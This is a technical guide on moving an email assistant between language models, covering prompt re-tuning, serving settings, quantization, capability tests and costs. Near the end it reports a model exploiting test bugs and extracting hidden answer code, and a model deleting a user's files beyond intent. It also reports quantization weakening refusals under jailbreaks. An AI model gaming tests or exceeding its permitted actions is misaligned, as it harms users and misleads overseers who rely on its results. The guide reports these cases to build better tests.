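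At a temperature of 0, the prompt shortened for Gemma 2 9B worked on all five other models, with an average accuracy of 96.7%, while the prompt shortened for Qwen 2.5 32B worked on none of the other models. At a temperature of 0.5, the procedure stopped earlier for Qwen, leaving about 97 tokens instead of 63, and that prompt worked on all five other models with 93.4% accuracy. The 63-token version seems to have lost something that the other models needed but Qwen didn't. The study used only two test inputs, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable.

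This would also explain why prompts tested on a cheap model did so well for Oved and colleagues. Those prompts were typically 1.29 times as long as the ones tuned on the expensive model, and had more commands and prohibitions relative to their length. The researchers suggest that a weak model fails on anything ambiguous, which pushes the editor to be explicit, and that a stronger model can use the extra clarity. This is a hypothesis, since they didn't test explicitness separately from the other differences.

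Whether a prompt carries over also depends on the task and the metric. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Modes*, searched for ten system prompts that would make a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model's writing more varied, then used them unchanged on Qwen models with 30 and 32 billion parameters. Diversity, scored by another model on a five-point scale, rose by 2.62 and 1.28 points, while quality fell by 0.45 and 0.11. One prompt from the method tells the model to answer from a different stakeholder's point of view. Any model that can follow this instruction will write something different, whereas a chess prompt has to help the model find one particular move. The email assistant's prompt has both kinds of instruction, and those about tone will probably carry over more easily than those about when to check the calendar.

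### Whether moving up is safer than moving down

Lesort and colleagues cite an older finding that prompts tuned on small models carry over to large ones, while prompts moved the other way lose performance. If so, the developer is at least moving prompts in the direction that works better. But Lesort and colleagues saw this pattern in only a few cases in their own experiments. Alfageeh and colleagues found no link with size, and the prompt from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma transferred better than the one from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen. Oved and colleagues tested moves to more expensive models, so their results can't show that moving to cheaper ones is worse.

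Chen and colleagues tested the same pairs of models in both directions. Prompts from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen worked about as well on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B as those models' own tuned prompts. Prompts from Llama and Mistral gave the small Qwen only 64–67% of the diversity gain it got from its own prompts. That supports the claim, but the researchers ran only one search per model, and the search on the small Qwen may have found better prompts. That would also explain why the small Qwen's prompts scored higher on quality and novelty than the 30-billion-parameter model's own prompts.

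So the claim is plausible but weakly supported, and it isn't a reason for the developer to skip re-tuning. All of these recent studies also used software-tuned prompts, and a prompt that someone has patched by hand for weeks may well contain more workarounds.

### Re-tuning on the production model

The procedure has four steps and needs two sets of test cases, one for tuning and one that the developer doesn't look at until the end.

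1. Run the prompt unchanged on the production model, and run a plain version that contains only the facts. If the plain version does as well, start from that.
2. Remove the workarounds one at a time. Leave each one out unless the pass rate drops. With dozens of them, it is quicker to do as delta debugging does and remove large groups first.
3. Read the remaining failures and edit the prompt to fix them. After each edit, rerun the cases that already passed.
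4. Run the original and final prompts on the unused cases.

Skipping the rerun of passing cases in step 3 can undo the benefit of the old prompt. In *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation*, Davari, Garg and colleagues (2025) moved prompts tuned on GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o for five tasks. The moved prompts started 1 to 3.4 points ahead of plain ones. After 15 rounds of re-tuning based on failures alone, the moved prompts were behind re-tuned plain prompts on four of the five tasks, though the gap was statistically clear on only two. On questions about a table of penguins, re-tuning lowered the moved prompt's accuracy from 95.8% to 92.3%.

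The researchers call it instruction loss when the editor, while fixing one failure, deletes a line that other cases depended on. To prevent this, they had a model also study the successes and list which parts of the prompt to keep. They also drew several suggestions at each step and merged them to filter out odd ones. With both changes, the penguin score rose to 98%, and the moved prompts scored higher than the ordinary re-tuning on all five tasks.

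In step 2, a developer who deletes everything the production model can do without may also end up with a prompt like the 63-token one that worked only on Qwen. It is better to delete workarounds but keep facts, even facts the tests pass without.

### The email prompt, step by step

The developer has 200 test emails, and the production model passes 170 of them with the prompt unchanged. The original sixty have to go in the tuning set, because the developer has been adjusting the prompt to pass them for weeks. Sixty of the newer ones join them, and the other 80 stay unused. Suppose the tuning goes as follows, with each change building on the ones the developer kept:

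| Prompt on the production model | Passes out of 120 | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 102 | |
| Facts only (lines 1, 2, 3 and 5) | 97 | Start from the tuned prompt |
| Remove line 6 (JSON warnings) | 102 | Leave out |
| Remove line 7 (list of dates) | 105 | Leave out |
| Remove line 8 (always check the calendar) | 98 | Put back |
| Remove line 9 (examples) | 101 | Find out why |
| Replace line 9 with "Sign replies as Dana" | 106 | Keep |
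| Limit line 4 to messages written by a person | 111 | Keep |
| Add a limit of 60 words per reply | 109 | Reject |

The production model took line 7 literally and put the list of dates in replies to customers. Removing line 8, which looked like a workaround, made the assistant offer times when Dana was busy. The six examples contained only one fact, how Dana signs her emails, so a single line could replace them. The word limit fixed three rambling replies but broke five that needed directions to a site. A developer who had rerun only the failures would have missed those five and kept the limit.

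On the 80 unused emails, the original prompt passes 68 and the new one passes 73. This is encouraging, but a five-email difference could be luck, so it needs a significance test. The differences of one or two emails in the table are even weaker evidence. If removing text from the prompt makes no clear difference, the shorter prompt is a reasonable choice because it costs less on every email.

The new prompt may well fail on the laptop, where the small model still needs the JSON warnings. The developer can keep the facts in one shared file and each model's workarounds in a separate file, to avoid sorting them again at the next swap.

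## Matching compression, settings and serving software

Besides having different weights from the production model, the small model on the laptop is usually compressed, and it runs on different software with different settings. The serving setup is everything around the weights that affects the output: compression, sampling settings, the chat template that formats the prompt, the context limit and the serving software. If the email assistant fails because of its serving setup, the developer will probably blame the model.

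Differences in compression, settings or serving software can greatly change a model's score. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis gave the same competition mathematics problems to eleven companies' hosted versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Willison (2025) reports in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* that six of them had a median score of 93.3%, but Amazon's version scored 83.3%, Microsoft Azure's 80% and CompactifAI's 36.7%. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, which probably explains its result. Azure's score was low because it was running an old version of vLLM, a program for serving models, that ignored the reasoning effort setting and ran every request at medium effort instead of high. Microsoft fixed this, and Azure's score rose to 93.3% within a week.

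### Sampling settings

If a request doesn't specify a temperature, the serving software uses a default. Llama.cpp and Ollama are common on laptops, and vLLM is common on servers. Their defaults are documented in Debian's August 2026 manual page *LLAMA-SERVER(1)*, Ollama's *Modelfile Reference*, and vLLM's *Generative Models*.

| Setting | Ollama | llama.cpp server | vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.8 | 0.8 | Model maker's value |
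| Top-k | 40 | 40 | Model maker's value |
| Top-p | 0.9 | 0.95 | Model maker's value |
| Min-p | 0 (off) | 0.05 | Model maker's value |

The last three settings remove unlikely tokens before the software draws the next token. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p. Min-p drops any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's.

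vLLM reads the maker's values from a file published with the weights, if there is one. Some hosting companies use the same file. Together AI's *Where can I locate the default parameter values for a specific model?* (2025) gives the file's temperature for Llama 3.3 70B as 0.6. The same model could therefore run at 0.6 on a hosted service and 0.8 in Ollama, unless its Ollama configuration sets another value.

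That difference is bigger than it looks. Temperature T changes a token's probability p as follows, after which the software rescales the results to add up to 1:

new probability ∝ p^(1/T)

Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model has a 90% chance of starting a calendar lookup and a 10% chance of writing the reply straight away. Ignoring the cut-offs, the chance of skipping the lookup is 6.0% at a temperature of 0.8 and 2.5% at 0.6. The assistant would skip the calendar more than twice as often on the laptop, which uses 0.8, even though the weights are the same.

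The developer can avoid this by setting every value explicitly. The right values may differ between the two models, because makers recommend different ones. Moonshot AI, for example, now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when its Kimi models reason before answering.

### Context limits and silent truncation

Ollama's documentation gives three different defaults for the context limit, the number of tokens a model can work with at once. *Modelfile Reference* says 2,048, and *FAQ* says 4,096. *Context length* says the default depends on graphics memory: about 4,000 tokens with less than 24 GiB, 32,000 with 24 to 48 GiB, and 256,000 above that. This third version is probably current, since a computing guide from Stanford also says that Ollama limits the context to 4,000 tokens on cards with less than 24 GB, whatever the model supports. The command `ollama ps` shows the limit in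 use.

llama.cpp starts from the limit stored with the model. By default, though, it will reduce this to as little as 4,096 tokens if memory is short, so the same command can produce different limits on two laptops.

Ollama recommends at least 64,000 tokens of context for agents. Llama 3.1 8B needs 1 GB of cache per 8,000 tokens, so that would take about 8 GB for the cache and 14 GB in total, which barely fits on a 16 GB laptop. Ollama can halve the cache by storing it at 8 bits, with a very small loss of precision. Storing it at 4 bits saves more, but the loss may be noticeable with long inputs.

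Programs also differ in how they handle a prompt that is too long. The local engine in Docker's *How to solve the context size issues with context packing* returns an error, so the developer knows at once. According to FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation*, Ollama drops the oldest messages and runs the model on the rest without returning an error. The reference for Ollama's Go package on pkg.go.dev lists a "truncate" option that controls this.

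Suppose someone sends the email assistant a thread of forty messages, each about 250 tokens long. The thread takes up 10,000 tokens, and the standing instructions and tool descriptions take up another 1,200. With a context limit of 4,096 tokens, at most the last eleven messages fit. If the customer gave the site's address in the first message, the assistant will ask for it again. The small model never received most of the thread, but it appears unable to follow a long one.

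The developer can check for this with the prompt's token count, which Ollama returns with each reply in the `prompt_eval_count` field (Ollama's *Generate a chat message* describes it). If the count stops rising as the test threads get longer, Ollama is cutting them.

### A template fault that looked like a weak model

An application sends a model a list of messages. The chat template joins them into a single sequence and adds special tokens that mark who wrote each message. The model was trained on one arrangement, and a small departure from it can make the output much worse.

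vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a good example. An engineer ran Moonshot's Kimi K2 on vLLM and gave it a test of about 4,000 requests, many of which called for a tool. On Moonshot's own service, the model made 1,286 tool calls, all in a valid format. On vLLM, it made 218 valid calls.

| | Moonshot's service | vLLM, first run | vLLM, after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls attempted | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
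| Valid calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |
| Invalid calls | 0 | 30 | 318 |

The engineer found three compatibility faults between Kimi K2 and vLLM, and nothing wrong with the weights. Someone who saw only the first run would conclude that the model can hardly ever identify when it needs a tool, which is also a common complaint about small models.

The first problem was a missing marker at the end of the prompt. Kimi's template adds a few tokens that open the assistant's turn, but only if the serving software passes it a certain option. For security reasons, vLLM passes only options that the template code declares by name, and Kimi's code accepted this one without declaring it. vLLM dropped the option without an error, and the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying. The engineer found this by applying the template outside vLLM and sending vLLM the finished text, which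 made most of the failures disappear. The Kimi team then declared the option.

The second fault appeared when an earlier message contained a tool call and no text. vLLM converted the empty text into a list, and the template, which was written for plain text, printed the list's code into the prompt. The Kimi team changed the template to handle both lists and plain text.

The third was in vLLM's tool-call parser. Kimi's format labels each call with "functions", the tool's name and a number, as in "functions.search:2". When earlier messages contained labels in another style, the model sometimes copied that style and wrote "search:2". The parser found no full stop in the label and threw away an otherwise valid call. Moonshot's own service avoids this by rewriting old labels before the model reads them.

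After the fixes, valid calls rose to 1,007 (the post's text gives 971). Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that appeared in earlier messages but were not available for the current request. Moonshot's service blocks these calls by restricting which tokens the model can choose, a feature vLLM lacked at the time. So Moonshot's perfect score was partly due to software that developers don't get when they download the weights.

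On a laptop, translating the template can also introduce mistakes. llama.cpp uses the template stored with the model, but Ollama's model files use a different template language from Kimi's, so someone may have to translate it.

### Moonshot's tests for hosting companies

Moonshot AI published a tool-call test in 2025 because its K2 model performed inconsistently across the companies hosting it and customers had no easy way to check, according to the company's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025). The test's successor, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, came out in 2026 with the Kimi K2.6 model.

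Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains why Moonshot built it. Users kept reporting strange benchmark scores, many of which came from the wrong sampling settings. Moonshot then found a stark difference on one benchmark between its own service and another company's. After testing more hosting companies, it concluded that such differences were widespread. Customers had no way to tell whether a bad result came from the model or from the host.

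The verifier has six checks:

| Check | What it exposes |
|---|---|
| Pre-verification | A service that doesn't enforce the required sampling settings |
| OCRBench (reading text in images) | Basic faults in image handling, in about five minutes |
| MMMU Pro (questions about images) | Faults in how the software prepares images |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Cache bugs and compression damage that only appear in long outputs |
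| K2VV ToolCall | Tool calls at the wrong times or in an invalid format |
| SWE-Bench (fixing real software) | Faults that appear over a whole coding task |

A service must pass the first check before taking the others. Moonshot publishes its own service's scores for comparison, including 98.4% on AIME 2025. The last check is not public because it depends on a separate environment for running code.

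The full set of checks took about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia H20 chips each, or 240 chip-hours. That is reasonable for a hosting company but far too much for someone with an email assistant. The check on sampling settings takes the least computing and covers the fault behind many of the original complaints. A developer could also adapt the tool-call check, using a few dozen emails and the model maker's service as the reference. OpenAI's compatibility test for gpt-oss also covers tool calls.

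### What quantization does to quality and refusals

Compression is harder to check because it can change what a model refuses to do without affecting its ordinary work. Developers may not know which compressed copy they have. When someone downloads a model through llama.cpp without naming a format, the program looks first for Q4_K_M, which uses roughly 4 to 5 bits per weight. A company server may run AWQ or GPTQ, two 4-bit methods that use sample data to decide how to round the weights.

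*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and format, using six models from four families. It compared three automatic measures of text quality with safety tests, including how often the model refused harmful requests. In nine combinations, quality improved or stayed within 2 percentage points of the original, while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine were AWQ or GPTQ copies, out of eleven such copies tested. A team that tested safety only when quality had dropped by more than 2 points would have approved all nine.

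Refusals fell most in the smallest models. They fell by 62 and 68 points in the AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama 3.2 1B, and by 55 points in a GPTQ copy of the small model Phi-2. The drop was 21 to 23 points for the 3-billion-parameter Llama and 12 to 16 points for the affected 7-billion-parameter models. A drop of 12 to 16 points is still serious, but it suggests that models with 7 or 8 billion parameters are less fragile than the headline figure implies. Q4_K_M did fairly well. None of its six copies was among the nine, and refusals changed by less than 3 points when another language model did the labelling, but one of the six failed the study's overall safety check.

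The study is limited because it has a single author, its largest models have about 7 billion parameters, and other language models did most of the judging. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first on 89.9% of the labels it checked and didn't change any of the main cases, but the two judges could share blind spots. The quality measures are also questionable. One rose by more than 8 points when Llama 3.2 1B was compressed to 4 bits, which is unlikely to be a real improvement. A team that tests quality with its own emails might notice damage that these measures missed.

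In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (November 2026), Kaya tested whether rounding affects refusals in any way that random errors of the same size wouldn't. For each weight, the rounding error is the 4-bit value minus the original. Kaya compared the real 4-bit copies with versions of the models in which that error was shuffled, replaced with random noise of equal size, or reversed in sign.

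Two of the three models, all with 3 to 4 billion parameters, clearly changed when compressed to 4 bits, but in opposite directions. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer to a harmful request, the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B went on to give harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. The 4-bit Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get a model to produce what it was trained to refuse), down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change.

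The random errors moved the models by up to about 7 points either way, but their average effect was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the rounding errors reversed the estimated effects. So 4-bit rounding does more than random noise, but the direction of its effect depends on the exact errors in a particular file. With Llama's rounding error halved, its ability to predict text was almost unchanged, but compliance still fell by 5.8 points. The usual quality check for a compressed model would probably have missed that drop.

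The two studies disagree about Llama 3.2 3B. In Kadadekar's tests, the AWQ copy refused 23 points fewer harmful requests than the original. In Kaya's, the AWQ copy showed no clear change, and the GPTQ copy complied less. The studies used different prompts and different files. Kaya's explanation is that each file has its own rounding errors, so studies of different files can get different results for the same model. If that is right, a published result for "Llama at 4 bits" is weak evidence about the copy on someone's laptop. Both studies found little change in refusals with Q4_K_M, which is reassuring for local use, although Kaya tested that format on only two models.

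The sample data used in compression matters as well. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compressed Llama 2 7B with three methods that also train the model on a few samples. The original complied with 0.3% of harmful requests. The 4-bit copies complied with 17–42% after training on ten harmless samples, and with 71–85% after training on ten that encouraged compliance. Scores on a standard quality test barely changed. These methods do more than round the weights, so the results don't apply to every 4-bit file. However, someone who downloads a compressed copy from a stranger usually can't tell how it was made.

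Kaya recommends 8 bits where memory allows, since no 8-bit copy in the study had a significant change in its rates after correction for multiple tests. A 16 GB laptop can run an 8-billion-parameter model at 8 bits if the context is short. At 4 bits, the only safe approach is to compare each file with the original on the requests that matter. For the email assistant, these should include sensitive but legitimate emails as well as harmful ones.

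### Small numerical differences

Even with the same precision and settings, two machines can give different replies to the same prompt. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Chips and programs use different orders, and a server may change the order depending on how many requests it is handling. The difference rarely matters unless two tokens are almost equally likely, when it can change which one the software picks and therefore the rest of the reply.

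Kaya's 8-bit copies show how much a tiny change to a model can alter its replies. Rerunning the original on the same software gave identical text every time. Depending on the model, only 7–35% of the copies' replies matched the original's word for word, and the judge gave a different verdict on 3–10% of the prompts. Yet the overall rate of harmful replies didn't change significantly, because the verdicts changed in both directions.

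A developer who moves the same model to another machine can expect some emails to change from pass to fail. If 14 of 200 results change, seven for the better and seven for the worse, there is nothing to fix. If 13 of the 14 get worse, something is probably wrong.

### Telling a serving fault from a model difference

When a model does worse than expected, the developer can work through the possible causes in this order, starting with the quickest:

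1. Set the temperature, cut-offs and reasoning effort to the model maker's recommended values, in every request.
2. Check the context limit in use, and compare the prompt's token count with the length of the longest test emails.
3. Run the same tests, with the same settings, on the model maker's own service. If the results are about the same there, the model is probably responsible, and the remaining steps are unnecessary.
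4. If the maker's service does clearly better, print the finished prompt and compare it with what the maker's template produces. Look for a missing marker at the end and for stray code in old messages.
5. Read the model's raw output before the parser touches it. A correct tool call that never reaches the application points to the parser.
6. Try an 8-bit or uncompressed copy on the same software. If that fixes the problem, it was the compression.

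Step 3 should cover all the tests, not just the failures, because some failures will pass on a second attempt wherever they are run. If the maker doesn't host the small model, a reasonable substitute is to run the uncompressed weights on a rented server with the software the maker recommends. The maker's service may include extra help, as Moonshot's does, so a gap in results doesn't always mean the local setup is broken. The developer may need to add the same help to the application.

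In the earlier example, the small model passed 150 of the 200 emails and the production model passed 170. Suppose the recommended sampling settings bring the small model to 152, and raising the context limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens brings it to 161. The small model scores 162 on its maker's own service, so there is no sign of a further fault. About half of the original gap of 20 came from the laptop's setup, and the developer's measurements of how well the two models agree are out of date. Some of the workarounds in the prompt may also have been compensating for the setup, so the setup is worth fixing before the developer sorts them.

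## Profiling the production model and testing its capabilities

The pass rate on the 200 test emails shows how often the production model fails, but not what it fails at. A model that skips calendar lookups and a model that answers Spanish emails in English can have the same pass rate but need different fixes. A capability profile separates these problems. It is a table of how a model performs on each ability the application uses, along with its speed, token use and cost.

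### Listing the abilities

The simplest way to list the abilities is to find each place where the code calls a model. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (2026) evaluates small models one call site at a time in a working home-automation system. The email assistant might have three call sites, one each for sorting messages, looking things up and writing the reply. A model can be good enough for one of them and too weak for the others.

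The list should also cover abilities the new model adds. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*, the reference page for its July 2026 flagship model, lists ten tools the model supports, including web search, a code interpreter and computer control. The developer needs to test only the ones the application will use. For Dana's landscaping firm, the useful additions are probably reading customers' photos, answering in Spanish, following very long threads, and rearranging a whole week of visits.

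| Ability | Test cases | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding when to call a tool | Emails that need the calendar and emails that don't | Precision, recall and F1 |
| Tool arguments | Requests such as "a week on Thursday" | Share of calls in a valid form, and share with the right values |
| Output format | Every email | Share of replies the application's parser accepts |
| Long documents | One fact at different places in threads of different lengths | Pass rate by length and position |
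| Multi-step tasks | Rearranging a week of visits | Share of whole tasks completed, and the first step that failed |
| Other languages | The same emails in Spanish | Pass rate compared with English |
| Images | Clear photos and unreadable ones | Share read correctly, and share of unreadable ones reported as such |
| Refusals | Harmful requests, and harmless ones that look similar | Share of each refused |

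### Deciding when to call a tool

A model can leave out a call it needed or make one it didn't. Recall measures the first kind of error and precision the second:

precision = correct calls ÷ calls made

recall = correct calls ÷ calls needed

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose 120 of the 200 emails need one calendar lookup each, and the other 80 need none.

| | Small model | Production model |
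|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 90 | 150 |
| Correct calls | 84 | 114 |
| Precision | 93% | 76% |
| Recall | 70% | 95% |
| F1 | 80% | 84% |

The F1 scores are close, but the production model is much better for this job. The small model missed 36 lookups, and each one could double-book Dana. The production model missed six and made 36 calls that were wrong or unnecessary, most of which only waste a little time and money. F1 weights precision and recall equally, so the developer should look at both.

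The scores also depend on what counts as a correct call. *ARCHER* (2026) requires a call to match the expected one in quantities, operation and place in the sequence. *Exploring the Meta-level Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) gives credit for any call that means the same thing. The looser rule suits the calendar, because looking up Thursday and looking up the whole week can both find the free slot.

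Repeated calls can inflate precision. If the assistant looks up Thursday four times, only one of those calls should count as correct. *AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating models, pairs each call with at most one expected call and reports redundant calls separately.

Under *ARCHER*'s formulas, an email scores zero on both measures when it needs no call and the assistant makes none. Averaging these scores over every email would therefore penalize the assistant for correctly ignoring a newsletter. It is better to add up the calls across all the emails before dividing, as *M^3-Bench* (2025) does, and to report separately how often the assistant correctly makes no call.

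### What size does for tool calling

Published tests suggest that a larger model is little better at simple tool calls. *AuditKIT* compared a 7-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used set of tool-calling tests. Both models got every call and argument right in 98% of cases in the simple category. The larger model more often declined to call a tool when none was relevant, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped, so the difference may have been due to chance.

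A model's family can matter more than its size. *Exploring the Meta-level Reasoning of Large Language Models* tested models on questions that take several lookups in data tables. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 did better than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, although larger Qwen 3 models did better than smaller ones.

Filling in a tool's arguments correctly seems to be harder than choosing the right tool. *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026) scored the two separately and found that closed models did better overall. Among the open models, Watt-tool-8B was best at choosing tools, with an F1 of 88.3%. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 was best at filling in arguments, but its F1 was only 75.5%.

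Most models tested in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) made two kinds of argument error. A type error is an argument of the wrong type, such as text where the tool expects a number. Llama 3.1 8B made many of these on one set of Python tools. A value error has the right form but the wrong content, such as the date of the wrong Thursday. Code can catch type errors by checking each call against the tool's schema, a formal description of the arguments it accepts. Catching value errors requires the developer to write down the right answer for each test email.

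These results may not carry over to the developer's own tools. In the same study, the 70-billion-parameter watt-tool-70B was right 97.5% of the time with Python tools, but only 74% with JavaScript and 65% with Java. *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling* (2025) describes a 350-million-parameter model that beat large models on one benchmark after being trained for that benchmark, but warns that the model may not do well with other tools.

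*Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, concludes that correct arguments and strict adherence to the schema matter more than parameter count, and that small models often match large ones when code validates their calls. That fits the results on simple calls. Email assistant tests with one obvious lookup will therefore probably show no difference between the two models. The tests should include emails where the need for a lookup is easy to miss, or where the model has to work out the date.

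### Long threads, languages, images and refusals

A long context limit shows only that a model accepts a long thread, not that it can find something in the middle of one. To test this, the developer can put one fact, such as a gate code, at different places in threads of different lengths, then send an email that can't be answered without it. Suppose the production model gets these results, out of 20 attempts each:

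| Thread length | Fact near the start | Fact in the middle | Fact near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 messages | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 messages | 19 | 19 | 20 |
| 200 messages | 17 | 12 | 20 |

The developer could now remove the code that splits forty-message threads, but should keep it for the rare thread of 200 messages. Each question is also worth running with only the message that contains the fact. If the model still fails, the length isn't the problem. In some test threads, the fact should change partway through. A customer who moves a visit from Tuesday to Friday leaves both days in the thread, and a model that is good at finding facts can still pick the old day.

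To test other languages, it is easiest to have a fluent speaker translate emails the assistant already handles correctly in English. The calendar lookups should be identical, so any difference in the calls comes from the language. The reply should also be in the sender's language, which small models get wrong more often. In the international tool-calling test, GPT-4o matched the user's language 97.95% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 90.51%.

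Image tests should include some photos that nobody could read. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, a collection of early reactions to GPT-5.6 Sol, describes a test in which Riley Goodside asked models to read "handwriting" that was actually random scribbles. Anthropic's Claude Fable responded that it couldn't read them, while Sol at high reasoning effort consistently made up an answer. If a customer sends a blurred photo of a delivery note, Dana needs the assistant to ask for a clearer photo.

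Refusal tests need to pair harmful requests with similar harmless ones, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests alone. For example, one customer might ask how long to keep a dog off the lawn after using weedkiller, and another might ask how much weedkiller would kill a neighbour's dog. The assistant should answer the first and refuse the second. Prompts written to get around a refusal need separate tests.

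A refusal can also be hard to spot. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) asked several versions of Claude for structured data, and some returned empty JSON because of security concerns. Empty JSON parses without an error, and a test that searches for phrases such as "I can't help" would also miss it.

### Why small errors matter in long tasks

Suppose a storm cancels a week of site visits to five customers, and Dana asks the assistant to reschedule them. The assistant has to read five emails, check the calendar five times, book five new slots and send five replies, which makes 20 steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, the errors are independent, and nothing corrects them, the whole task succeeds with probability p²⁰.

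| Success per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 98% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |

Raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% more than doubles the share of 20-step tasks that succeed, though a test of single calls would show a gain of only four percentage points. At the 98% that both models scored on simple calls in *AuditKIT*, about one 20-step task in three would fail.

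The assumptions behind this table are rarely true. Errors tend to cluster in difficult tasks. If half the tasks are easy and have no errors, and the other half have 90% success per step, the average per step is still 95%, but 56% of the tasks succeed instead of 36%. An assistant that notices and repairs half its mistakes also does better, with an effective success rate of 97.5% per step and 60% of its tasks completed. But a mistake that stays in the prompt can cause more mistakes. If the assistant misreads one address, it may work out the wrong driving time for every visit that day.

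A model's success rate on single steps doesn't reliably predict whether it will complete a whole task, so the developer has to run whole tasks. When a task fails, it helps to record the first step that went wrong, because later errors may only be consequences of it.

The developer should also check how the model passed each test. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. METR (2026) found that the model exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden strategies more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measurement depended heavily on how METR counted such cases.

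The email assistant could do something similar by deleting an existing appointment to free up a slot. A test that checked only the new booking would pass. The test should compare the whole calendar and the outbox before and after, and fail if anything changed that shouldn't have. This matters more with a model that can take more actions. Mowshowitz reports that, according to OpenAI's documentation, GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, and quotes a user who said that Sol had deleted almost all the files on his Mac.

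### Speed, tokens and cost

Operational profiling measures the time, tokens, tool calls and cost required for each answer, and how often requests fail when many arrive at once. The developer should record the median and upper percentiles of each measure as well as the average. For example, 95% of emails take no longer than the 95th percentile of response time.

Suppose 1,000 emails on the production model cost the following:

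| Type of email | Number | Cost each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 940 | $0.018 | $16.92 |
| Long thread or several lookups | 50 | $0.11 | $5.50 |
| Whole week rearranged | 10 | $0.72 | $7.20 |

The median cost is 1.8 cents per email, so a budget based on it would allow $18 per 1,000 emails. The actual cost is $29.62, and ten emails account for about a quarter of it. The original sixty tests, all ordinary emails about meetings, would have shown none of this. Estimating upper percentiles also takes more data. Of 200 emails, ten lie above the 95th percentile but only two lie above the 99th, too few to estimate it.

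Long tasks cost so much partly because the application sends the whole prompt again after every tool call. If the prompt starts at P tokens and each step adds s more, then n requests use this many input tokens in total:

total input = nP + s × n(n − 1) ÷ 2

With a starting prompt of 2,000 tokens and 500 more per step, 20 requests use 135,000 input tokens. At GPT-5.6 Sol's promotional price of $4 per million, that comes to 54 cents. Most providers charge less for text that repeats the start of an earlier prompt, since they can reuse the computation. With repeated text billed at Sol's cached price of $0.40 per million, the same task would cost about 10 cents, not counting output or any charge for storing the cache. The saving depends on the start of the prompt staying identical. OpenAI says in *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) that its own agent software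 adds new material only at the end of the history for this reason. An email assistant that updates the current time at the top of the prompt before every request would lose most of the discount.

Some prices also jump at a threshold. OpenAI's price list has separate rates for GPT-5.6 Sol prompts of more than 272,000 tokens. In an example from *The 272K Tripwire* (Vaughan, 2026), based on July's prices, a request with 300,000 input tokens and 50,000 output tokens would have cost $3.00 at the ordinary rates. It cost $5.25 because the higher rates applied to the whole request.

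OpenAI itself underestimated usage when it released GPT-5.6 Sol. It had raised the context limit in its agent products from 272,000 tokens to 372,000. Within days, Tibo Sottiaux of its Codex coding-agent team said in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz that this had "resulted in more usage being charged than intended", and that the model was also using multiple agents slightly more than planned at high reasoning effort. OpenAI put the limit back to 272,000 while it worked on the problem. A longer limit lets more history build up before the software shortens it, and every later request includes that history.

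Such a change can be large. In *GPT-5.6 Sol Uses Twice the Tokens of GPT-5.5*, Schmalbach compared one Codex user's logs from two 14-day periods with about 1,700 sessions each. Tokens per session rose from 7.30 million to 16.45 million, at the same list price per token. The sessions involved different work, and part of the increase may have come from the changes that Sottiaux described. Even so, the result is far from the 54% improvement in token efficiency on coding tasks that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced, according to the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 in *Codex大改版口碑塌房，GPT-5.6成了Token刺客* (2026). According to the same report, Sottiaux said one task can use five to ten times as many tokens on the Ultra setting as on Medium. General efficiency claims are therefore not much use for budgeting, and the developer has to measure token use on the application's own tasks, at the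 reasoning effort it will use.

Upper percentiles matter even more for response time. OpenAI points out that if a task takes 30 model requests, an extra second on each adds up. A task with many requests is also more likely to include a rare delay. If one request in a hundred is very slow, and the delays are independent, 26% of 30-request tasks will include at least one slow request.

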